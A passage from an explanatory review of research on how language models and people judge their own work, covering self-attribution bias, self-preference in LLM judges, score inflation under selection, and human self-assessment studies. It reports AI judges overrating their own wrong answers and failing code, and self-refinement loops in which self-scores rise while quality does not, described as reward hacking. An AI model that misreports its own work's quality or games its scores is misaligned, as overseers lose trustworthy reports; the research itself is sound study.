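Models also rate their own work more leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate computer code and actions for correctness or risk. Items appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own turn, in which case the model rated them in that turn or a later one. Every model showed self-attribution bias in at least some tests, meaning that it rated items more favourably when they appeared in its own turn.

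The clearest evidence comes from a test of code correctness, because running the code showed which solutions worked. Khullar and colleagues evaluated the ratings with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a working solution gets a higher rating than a failing one.

When GPT-5 rated its own code, AUROC was 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. This means that out of 100 pairs of working and failing code, it put about 1 in the wrong order in the neutral format, 11 in the same turn and 8 in a later turn. The ratings rose more for failing code than for working code, so subtracting a fixed amount from every self-rating would not remove the problem.

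The bias was much weaker when a model rated another model's code. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC for GPT-5's code stayed at 0.99 even when the code appeared in Claude's own turn. A developer who tests a self-checking system on code it didn't write could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own code.

Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce the bias. In the neutral format, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

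The results were less consistent for text the models had not written. Seven of the ten models rated essays from elsewhere as more harmful on average when the essays appeared in the models' own turns, the opposite of the usual bias.

### Telling the explanations apart

The fine-tuning experiment is good evidence that training affects spontaneous correction, because the model's training changed while the markers and errors stayed the same. Training explains lenient ratings less well. Reasoning models usually learn from many examples of self-correction and had almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests, but Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too. Learning to correct mistakes while writing evidently does not guarantee a fair rating afterwards.

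There is also direct evidence that role markers matter. Tsui compared a model's internal activity when the error was in its own turn and when it was in the user's message. Subtracting the average difference made the model process its own error more like a user's error. On grade-school maths problems with inserted errors, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" barely changed this part of the activity, so "Wait" probably works in another way.

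But role markers alone cannot explain why GPT-5 was lenient towards its own code while Claude was not lenient towards GPT-5's code in the same position. Models may recognise or prefer their own style, or they may show commitment, a tendency to stand by an answer already given.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models become committed to their own answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then made a final choice. The second prompt showed or hid its first answer and sometimes included advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Without any advice, it never changed a visible answer.

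The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. Style cannot explain this result, because the answer was a single letter. The model also wasn't simply copying the visible answer, since it changed that answer 74.5% of the time on a very easy question when the researchers had swapped in a wrong one.

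This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that stated authorship had little effect, but the experiments differed. Kumaran and colleagues removed the bias by attributing an answer to someone else, whereas Khullar and colleagues tried to create it in a new conversation by telling the model that the code was its own. Stated authorship may be able to cancel a commitment that the conversation has created, but not create one by itself.

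Kumaran and colleagues' results also help explain why models that stand by wrong answers can abandon right ones when told to find problems, as GPT-3.5 often did in Huang and colleagues' tests. When advice contradicted an earlier answer that Gemma could not see, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Supporting advice changed its confidence by close to the right amount. A prompt that asserts there is a mistake could therefore make a model too willing to change its answer when it would otherwise be too reluctant.

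Models can also struggle to abandon a long stretch of reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models usually recognised when a passage of reasoning addressed the wrong question, but when the same passage appeared at the start of their own reasoning, they often carried on with it, and accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but after a passage with mistakes or a full solution to a slightly different question, accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. The models were also poor at recognising passages that addressed the right question but contained mistakes, even when asked to judge them outside their own reasoning.

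### What a fresh context can fix

The simplest remedy is to have the model judge its answer in a new conversation that contains only the task and the answer. This is still intrinsic self-correction, because the judge is the same model. The new conversation removes the marker that identifies the answer as the model's own, along with any reasoning that could commit the model to it. This raised the AUROC of GPT-5's ratings of its own code from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99.

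A fresh context made less difference in an experiment on finding specific errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them under different conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error.

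| Review | Planted errors found (%) | Reported problems that matched (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original conversation | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Twice, in the original conversation | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| New conversation, with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| New conversation, without the request | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |

The fresh review without the request was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review there. All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The experiment is small, and Song excluded one set of single-review results because the records were unreliable. Including it would have made the fresh review's advantage over a single review significant. The planted errors were also not the model's own, and Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when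 models judged their own work, so the experiment may understate how much a fresh review helps a model catch its own mistakes.

Moving a model's answer to a new conversation doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. In Tsui's test of natural errors, models corrected at most 10.8% of their own mistakes when these appeared in a user's message. At that rate, a model that starts with 80% accuracy improves only if it changes fewer than 2.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The answer's wording also stays the same, so the model may still favor its own style.

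Repeating the fresh review has limited value because a model tends to miss the same errors each time. A follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), found that two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 caught 42.7% of the planted errors between them. Replacing one with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different ones. Either way, the additional errors were caught through external feedback from a second model.

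## Do models favour their own work, and does repetition enlarge the bias?

Many language models rate their own work higher than it deserves, but the bias varies greatly between models and shrinks under stricter controls. When a model repeatedly revises its work, its scores for that work can rise much faster than the quality does. Favouritism is only part of the reason. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version also keeps errors that happened to raise the score, so scores would rise faster than quality even if the judge did not favour its own text.

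### Separating bias from a justified preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Unlike self-attribution bias, it can appear when nothing in the conversation marks the text as the judge's own. A judge may also prefer its own outputs because they are better. If a model's answers are better than a rival's in 80 of 100 comparisons, a fair judge would choose them 80 times. Measuring the bias therefore requires an independent assessment of quality.

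An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with each other's. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both judge fairly and GPT-4 prefers its own summaries 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own 30% of the time. The two rates added up to more than 100% for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

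Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour text they recognise as their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and their self-preference rose as recognition did. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even when the label was false. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2, so the evidence that recognition causes self-preference is only suggestive.

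Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, familiarity. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token of a text easy to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big).$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the text's perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking tokens it had given a high probability. Most of the open models tested favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did, and for most of them it made little difference who had written the reply.

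Wataoka and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This difference of 0.52 was the largest among the eight models tested. Three models had negative values, meaning they agreed with people more often when people preferred the other reply. But people preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of its comparisons, so the ones it lost were probably closer. Any judge disagrees with people more often on close calls, so some of the 0.52 may be ordinary error rather than bias.

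### When the model's own answer is wrong

Questions with checkable answers give a more reliable measure of quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 models compared their answers with those of seven others on maths, general knowledge and programming. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own work was mostly justified. When it chose its own answer on maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, it was correct 97% of the time.

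When its own answer was the wrong one, however, it chose that answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on general knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but, when they were wrong, tended to choose their own answer more often. These cases matter most for self-correction, since only wrong answers can be improved.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that gets a question wrong is usually also a poor judge of answers to that question. If it guesses between two answers, it will pick its own wrong one half the time even without favouritism. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement.

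Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but this was only 0.3 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B's original rate was 62.0%, of which 19.3 points remained as real bias after the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment with GPT-5 judging quality, GPT-4 was about 20 points *less* likely to favour its own inferior summaries than another model's.

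This control changes the explanation more than the consequence, because a model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones will leave its mistakes in place whether or not it favours its own work. The explanation still matters for choosing a remedy, since hiding who wrote an answer cannot help a judge that lacks the knowledge to assess it.

Models show some self-preference even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a reply contained commas or code passed a test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as failing code by unrelated models. This ratio compares small error rates, as GPT-5 was right on 97% of all code verdicts. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems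 by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so harder problems don't fully explain it. On the instruction-following test, only two of 12 judges had a statistically significant bias. Self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and output length than to perplexity, which weakens the explanation that judges favour text that is familiar to them.

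### Evidence from recent models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight anonymous answers. The table compares the average rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven gave them, where 1 is best. These averages are calculated from the published win rates and differences in rank. The last column shows how much higher each model scored its own answers than the other models did, on a scale of 0 to 5.

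| Model | Place given by others | Place given by itself | Places gained | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
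| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Scores and ranks can give different results because some judges are stricter with everyone. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second, so it could hardly move them up by more than one place, and the change in rank can't show whether it had a stronger bias.

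The study compares each model's rankings with those of other models, not with those of doctors, whose review was still incomplete. A model that ranks its own answer unusually high could be seeing merits the other judges miss, but it is unlikely that all eight models were right to rank their own work higher.

Other recent results are mixed. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which uses human labels and six control judges, found self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related model. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own model family when rating replies to complaints, though GPT-5 did so least. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in GPT-OSS-120B. When summaries had similar lengths, its ratings of its own were within 1.5 points of the other judges' ratings. In *Generating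 Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge preferred its own family's feedback 2.78 percentage points less often than other judges did.

### Bias that grows during revision

These experiments mostly compare answers from different models. In a self-critique loop, the same model writes every draft, so overrating them all by the same amount would not change which one it keeps. The bias becomes more damaging if it grows from one draft to the next.

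In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this bias grows with repetition in six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The tasks were translating from four languages into English, writing a text with about 30 given words, and solving maths problems. Each model scored its draft, revised it and scored the revision, for up to ten rounds. It kept a revision only if it gave it a higher score than the previous version.

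They used two statistics. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for output $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its true quality, the bias is the average difference,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i).$$

An average can hide an imbalance. If three outputs are underrated by 1 point and a fourth is overrated by 3, the bias is zero. The second statistic, distance skewness, detects this. With $x_i = \hat\theta_i - \theta_i$, let $D$ be the average of $|x_i-x_j|$ over all pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself, and let $T$ be the average of $|x_i+x_j|$ over the same pairs. Then

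$$\text{skewness} = 1-\frac{D}{T}.$$

It is 0 when the differences are symmetrical around zero and 1 when the model misjudges every output by the same amount in the same direction. In the example with four outputs, it is 0.33.

For translations, each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds:

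| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed little beyond the opening words, which went from "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently". The human scores for the three versions were −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4 gave them −11, −10 and a perfect 0.

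An automatic measure did show the translations becoming more fluent and easier to understand. The models had improved the English without fixing the meaning. To test whether style also affected the scores, Xu and colleagues had the models paraphrase another system's translations. Quality fell, but the models' own scores rose. This fits a preference for their own style, although a failure to detect lost meaning would produce the same result.

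A model's outputs can improve even as its bias grows. On the word task, GPT-3.5 used every given word in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own success rose faster.

The bias grew less in larger models. In Llama 2 70B it levelled off after the fifth round, while in the 7B and 13B versions it kept rising. External feedback helped more. When a separate program compared each translation with a reference and reported the location, type and severity of errors, the models' translations improved over successive rounds. GPT-4 corrected the sentence about mice in two revisions, and its score from human raters rose from −11 to −1. The program did not supply the corrections, so GPT-4 could repair the translation once the errors were identified.

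### Higher self-scores without better essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar divergence in essay editing, with a stronger human comparison. They took 23 personal essays from college applications and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 act as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored each essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three people from a team of 23 with humanities backgrounds rated each version on the judge's criteria.

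GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Only the human ratings for grammar and punctuation kept improving along with the model's scores. Human ratings for the depth of ideas, detail and style levelled off after one round or later declined. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the human ratings of them were rising by the later rounds.

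Pan and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not. They suggest that author and judge share misconceptions because they are the same model. But the same GPT-3.5 gave scores close to the human ratings when it judged each essay alone, without the earlier drafts and feedback. If shared misconceptions were the main cause, those scores should have risen too. Sharing the conversation therefore seems to matter more.

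A further comparison supports this. The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one saw more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 original essays, this does not prove that it disappeared.

### How selection inflates scores

Every rewritten essay replaced the previous one, whatever its score. The translation experiment kept only revisions with higher scores, and that rule inflates scores by itself. Suppose a model writes several drafts and scores each one as

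$$S = Q + E,$$

where $Q$ is the draft's quality and $E$ is the judge's error. Let both be independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge is fair on average and has no taste for its own text.

The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of four draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.03 on average, so the best of four scores averages $1.03 \times 1.41 = 1.46$. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so they contribute equally to a high score. The chosen draft is therefore only 0.73 better than average. The other 0.73, half of the apparent gain, is error.

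More drafts increase both the real gain and the inflation:

| Drafts to choose from | Average score of the chosen draft | Its average quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the general result for normally distributed scores. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $m_N$ is the average largest value of $N$ standard normal draws, then

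$$\text{average true gain} = \rho\,\sigma_Q\,m_N.$$

The proof splits quality into a part the score predicts and a remainder unrelated to it. Choosing by score can't favour drafts with a good remainder, so the remainder averages zero and only the predicted part counts. In the example, $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$, and $0.71 \times 1.03 = 0.73$. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 would need about 31 drafts to match a perfect judge with four.

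Selection also raised the measured bias of real models. Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B score candidate translations and pick the one it scored highest. They measured a bias of 8.75 with one candidate, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. The model's parameters and scoring instructions did not change.

Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs and choose the best by scoring them without running them. Tests then measured how well the programs worked. With two candidates, the program Haiku chose scored 84% as high on the tests as the best one available. With 32 candidates, this fell to 73%. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, the figure fell only from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance.

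The exact formula does not apply to these scores, which were coarse and bunched together rather than normally distributed. A rank-based correlation predicted the results much better than the ordinary one. Still, judges that tracked quality more closely produced larger gains from the same number of candidates in the tests.

### Shared errors and repeated selection

Independent errors are relatively easy to expose. If the judge scores the winning draft again with a new, independent error, the average score drops from 1.46 to 0.73, the draft's true quality. Averaging four independent scores for each draft before choosing would raise the winner's true quality from 0.73 to 0.92.

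Neither method works if the model misunderstands the text in the same way each time it reads it. A model that misunderstands a Yoruba sentence may mistranslate it and then, for the same reason, give the translation the same high score every time.

Repetition makes shared errors worse because the easy improvements run out. Suppose each round produces four variants of the current draft. At first they vary equally in quality and in features that the judge wrongly rewards, so half of the rise in score reflects better quality. After several rounds, the variance in quality might be only 0.1, while the variance in the wrongly rewarded features is still 1. Choosing the highest-scoring variant would then raise the score by 1.08 on average but quality by only 0.10, less than a tenth of the gain. If the judge rewards something that makes the text worse, score and quality can become negatively correlated,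 and selection then lowers quality.

Written feedback can have the same effect without any selection, because it reveals to the author what the judge scores highly. This may have happened with the essays.

Gains also run out when results are measured independently of the model's scores. *GIER* (2025) tested five rounds of self-refinement. A measure of how much relevant evidence the model found for scientific claims changed by +8.3%, +5.4%, +1.7%, +0.1% and −0.9% in successive rounds. The model's decisions about the claims did not become more accurate.

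Revising only low-scoring drafts also creates a false impression of improvement. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents reviewed their own research and revised it when the score fell below a threshold. Scores for ideas and experiments rose by 2 to 3 points on average for two of the agents. Some of that rise would occur by chance, because a draft that scored low through bad luck tends to score higher next time. Scores for the written papers usually stayed the same or fell, so repeated self-review does not always inflate scores.

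### Which remedies work

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the author of each answer, self-preference fell by only 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made almost no difference. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, using yes-or-no criteria reduced the bias compared with choosing between two answers, but did not remove it.

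Studies disagree on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it made models less likely to defend wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length did best. Using the control for difficult questions, Roytburg and colleagues found less self-preference with reasoning in some models but more in the Qwen models. Even if reasoning does not reduce favouritism, it could still help a self-improvement loop by making the judge more accurate.

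In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of judges from different model families was more accurate and less biased than its individual members, though some bias remained. A panel is a form of external feedback. It works best when the judges make different errors, because a majority vote cannot remove a misconception that most of them share.

Rescaling a judge's scores leaves the drafts in the same order, so it cannot improve the choice between them. Reddy and Karmakar instead trained a small model to predict test results from the judge's score and features of the code, which reduced the average scoring error from 0.352 to 0.146. Showing the judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate.

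## How accurately do people judge their own work?

People who rate their own abilities highly perform only somewhat better than people who rate theirs low. But on simple tasks, people often notice a mistake right after making it, without any feedback. These findings are compatible because judging one's overall ability is different from noticing a particular mistake.

Most research on self-assessment measures the correlation, across people, between how they rate their performance and how well they perform. But to decide which answers to revise, people need discrimination, the ability to tell which of their own answers are wrong. Suppose three students predict that they will score 80%, 90% and 100% on a test, then score 50%, 60% and 70%. Their predictions correlate perfectly with their scores, and each student is overconfident by 30 points, but neither fact shows whether the students can tell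 which of their answers are wrong.

### Correlations across people

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or other people's assessments. The average correlation was 0.29. If self-ratings and performance both follow a normal distribution, someone who gives themselves an above-average rating has about a 59% chance of performing above average.

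The correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's expression whether they are lying, to 0.63 for language skills. Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback explains much of this difference, since language learners get it constantly, while people seldom find out whether someone was lying to them. If they are right, someone who judges their work well without feedback today may be relying on feedback they received years ago.

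Later meta-analyses give similar results, although the correlation for language is lower. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* reports an overall correlation of 0.32. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* reports 0.466 for language, from more than 68,500 people. The earlier correlation of 0.63 came from a meta-analysis of about 2,500 people.

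Zell and Krizan also compared the correlations under different conditions:

| Comparison | Meta-analyses in each group | Average correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a specific skill or a general ability | 7 | 0.28 and 0.18 |
| Objective or subjective measure of performance | 4 | 0.30 and 0.22 |
| Familiar or unfamiliar task | 2 | 0.32 and 0.26 |
| Simple, moderately complex or complex task | 2 | 0.32, 0.21 and 0.20 |
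| Self-rating after or before the task | 4 | 0.29 and 0.27 |

The best-supported finding is that people judge themselves more accurately when the question is specific. A basketball player can judge their free throws more easily than their athleticism, partly because people can define athleticism in whatever way flatters them. The evidence that complexity matters is much weaker, since the average correlation of 0.32 for simple tasks combines two meta-analyses that found 0.10 and 0.53. Zell and Krizan did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant. They also point out that subjective measures, such as a supervisor's rating, contain more error, which would lower the correlation even if people knew their own abilities equally well.

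Explicit criteria also seem to matter. In the language meta-analysis, the correlation varied with whether people had criteria to judge themselves by, what kind of criteria they had, and whether they had been trained in self-assessment.

### Telling good work from bad

Research on reading comes closer to measuring the ability that revision requires. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one and then take a test on each. Researchers calculate a separate correlation for every reader, usually the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. It compares every pair of texts that differ in both rating and test score:

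$$G = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the text with the higher rating also has the higher score, and $D$ is the number in which it has the lower score. Gamma is 1 if the reader puts every pair in the right order and 0 if half are in the wrong order.

In their meta-analysis *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020) found an average correlation of 0.24 between readers' judgments of their comprehension and their test scores. That means readers correctly judged which of two texts they had understood better about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

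Readers can judge their own understanding more accurately even when no one tells them how well they understood. According to *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, the average gamma for adults was 0.27 without help and 0.70 when they listed keywords for each text after a delay. These values correspond to putting 64% and 85% of pairs in the right order. Immediately after reading, people can recall details and mistake this for understanding. Later the details have faded, so how easily they recall the main ideas is a better guide to how well they understood the text. The benefit is less consistent in children.

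The low average may partly reflect how researchers measure comprehension. *Metacomprehension*, a review of this research, argues that the usual method may limit accuracy and describes another method with which people judged their understanding well. These readers were also predicting their results on a future test, whereas someone revising an essay or a calculation is judging work they have already done.

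### The Dunning–Kruger debate

People who perform badly may have particular trouble recognising it. In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than 12% of the others, but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning attribute this to a "dual burden", meaning that the skills people lack are also the ones they would need to see their mistakes.

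Critics argue that low scorers could show larger errors even if weak and strong students judged themselves equally well. Fortune (2023) points out that the top scorers placed themselves at only the 68th percentile, six points above where the bottom scorers placed themselves. If most people rate themselves a little above average, the lowest scorers will have the largest errors because their actual rank is furthest from that estimate.

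Results from many studies fit this explanation. The meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.32 also found that the lowest quarter of performers overestimated themselves by 37 percentile points, while the highest quarter underestimated themselves by 20. A single rule for everyone can produce both figures. Suppose people overrate themselves by 9 points on average, and each 10-point difference in true rank changes their estimate by only 2.3 points. The lowest quarter, at about the 12.5th percentile, would then place themselves near the 50th, and the highest quarter, at about the 87.5th, would place themselves near the 68th. These two figures don't prove the rule is right, but they can be explained without a special deficit among poor performers.

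*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* raises a related objection. The size of a person's overestimate is their estimate minus their score, so comparing it with the score puts the score on both sides of the comparison. If estimates $y$ and scores $x$ are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between $y-x$ and $x$ is

$$\frac{-\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(x)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x)}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71.$$

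Random numbers will therefore show a strong "effect". But people's estimates would also be random if nobody had any idea how well they had done, and low scorers would then really overestimate themselves. Their error can be real, but it does not by itself show that they are worse judges than everyone else.

Kruger and Dunning had other evidence for that claim. Students who were weak at grammar, for example, graded other students' grammar less accurately. This result avoids the autocorrelation problem, because the grader's own score is not part of the measure of grading accuracy.

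The best test would compare how well weak and strong performers distinguish their own successes from their failures. Multiple-choice tests can distort this comparison, because a weak student who guesses may correctly feel unsure and still get the answer right by luck, which makes their judgement look worse than it was. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only tests in which people had to recall the answer. It is a meta-analysis of 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied items such as word pairs and predicted which ones they would remember. People who remembered more were slightly worse at distinguishing what they would remember from what they would forget, with a correlation of −0.10. They were underconfident, and remembered more of the items they had expected to forget.

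This is evidence against a general rule that skilled people judge themselves better, but it does not refute the dual burden in grammar or logic. Spotting a grammatical mistake takes much the same knowledge as avoiding one, whereas predicting whether a word will come to mind later takes different skills from remembering it. The dual burden is therefore most plausible for tasks where checking and answering depend on the same knowledge.

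### How a person can detect their own error

A person who has just chosen the answer that seemed best needs some reason to judge it wrong. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out mathematically when such a reason can exist. In their basic example, a person decides whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The brain receives a noisy signal $x$, which averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion. The person answers "right" if the signal is positive and "left" if negative. If the signal's standard deviation is 1, the person is correct about 84% of the time.

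**Confidence from the same evidence.** In the simplest model, which Fleming and Daw call first-order, confidence depends only on the signal that produced the choice. If both directions are equally common, the probability that the movement was to the right is

$$P(\text{right}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

A person who receives a signal of +0.3 answers "right" with 65% confidence, and one who receives a signal of +2 gives the same answer with 98% confidence. Their confidence cannot fall below 50%, because they would have answered "left" if the signal had favoured it. They can still discriminate, since their 65% answers will be wrong more often than their 98% ones, but they can never conclude that an answer was probably wrong. With more than two options, confidence can fall below 50%, but the chosen answer still looks at least as good as any other.

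**Confidence from later evidence.** Now suppose the person answers "right" after a signal of +0.3, and then a second, independent signal of −1 arrives. The signals add up to −0.7, and the same formula gives a 20% probability that the movement was to the right. The person can now recognise the error.

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, confidence in a choice is based on a signal partly separate from the one behind the choice. The part of the mind that judges the choice has access to the answer but not directly to the signal that led to it, much like someone judging another person's decision. Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The answer was "right", but the judging signal is −1.

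1. A signal of −1 is 7.4 times as likely if the movement was to the left. On this evidence alone, the probability that "right" was correct is 12%.
2. The choice is also evidence. Given the judge's signal, the person would answer "right" 50% of the time if the movement was to the right and 12% of the time if it was to the left. The choice is therefore about 4 times as likely if it was correct.
3. Dividing 7.4 by 4 leaves odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of "left". Confidence in the original answer is 35%.

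The judge concludes that the answer was probably wrong, but less firmly than its own signal would suggest. It could not have reached this conclusion if its signal had been identical to the one that produced the answer. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, simulated people detected more errors when the judge's signal was precise and fewer as the correlation between the two signals approached 1. A judge with excellent evidence can therefore still be unable to find errors if the same evidence produced them.

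The model also explains why overconfidence and poor discrimination can occur separately. Someone who underestimates the noise in their signals will be too confident even if those signals separate right answers from wrong ones well.

The model makes a less obvious prediction that making a choice should improve a later judgement of confidence, because the choice itself carries information. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment with anagrams, where people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when they gave it after deciding than before. The model also predicts lower confidence after a decision, but that difference was not statistically significant.

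### Where the separate evidence comes from

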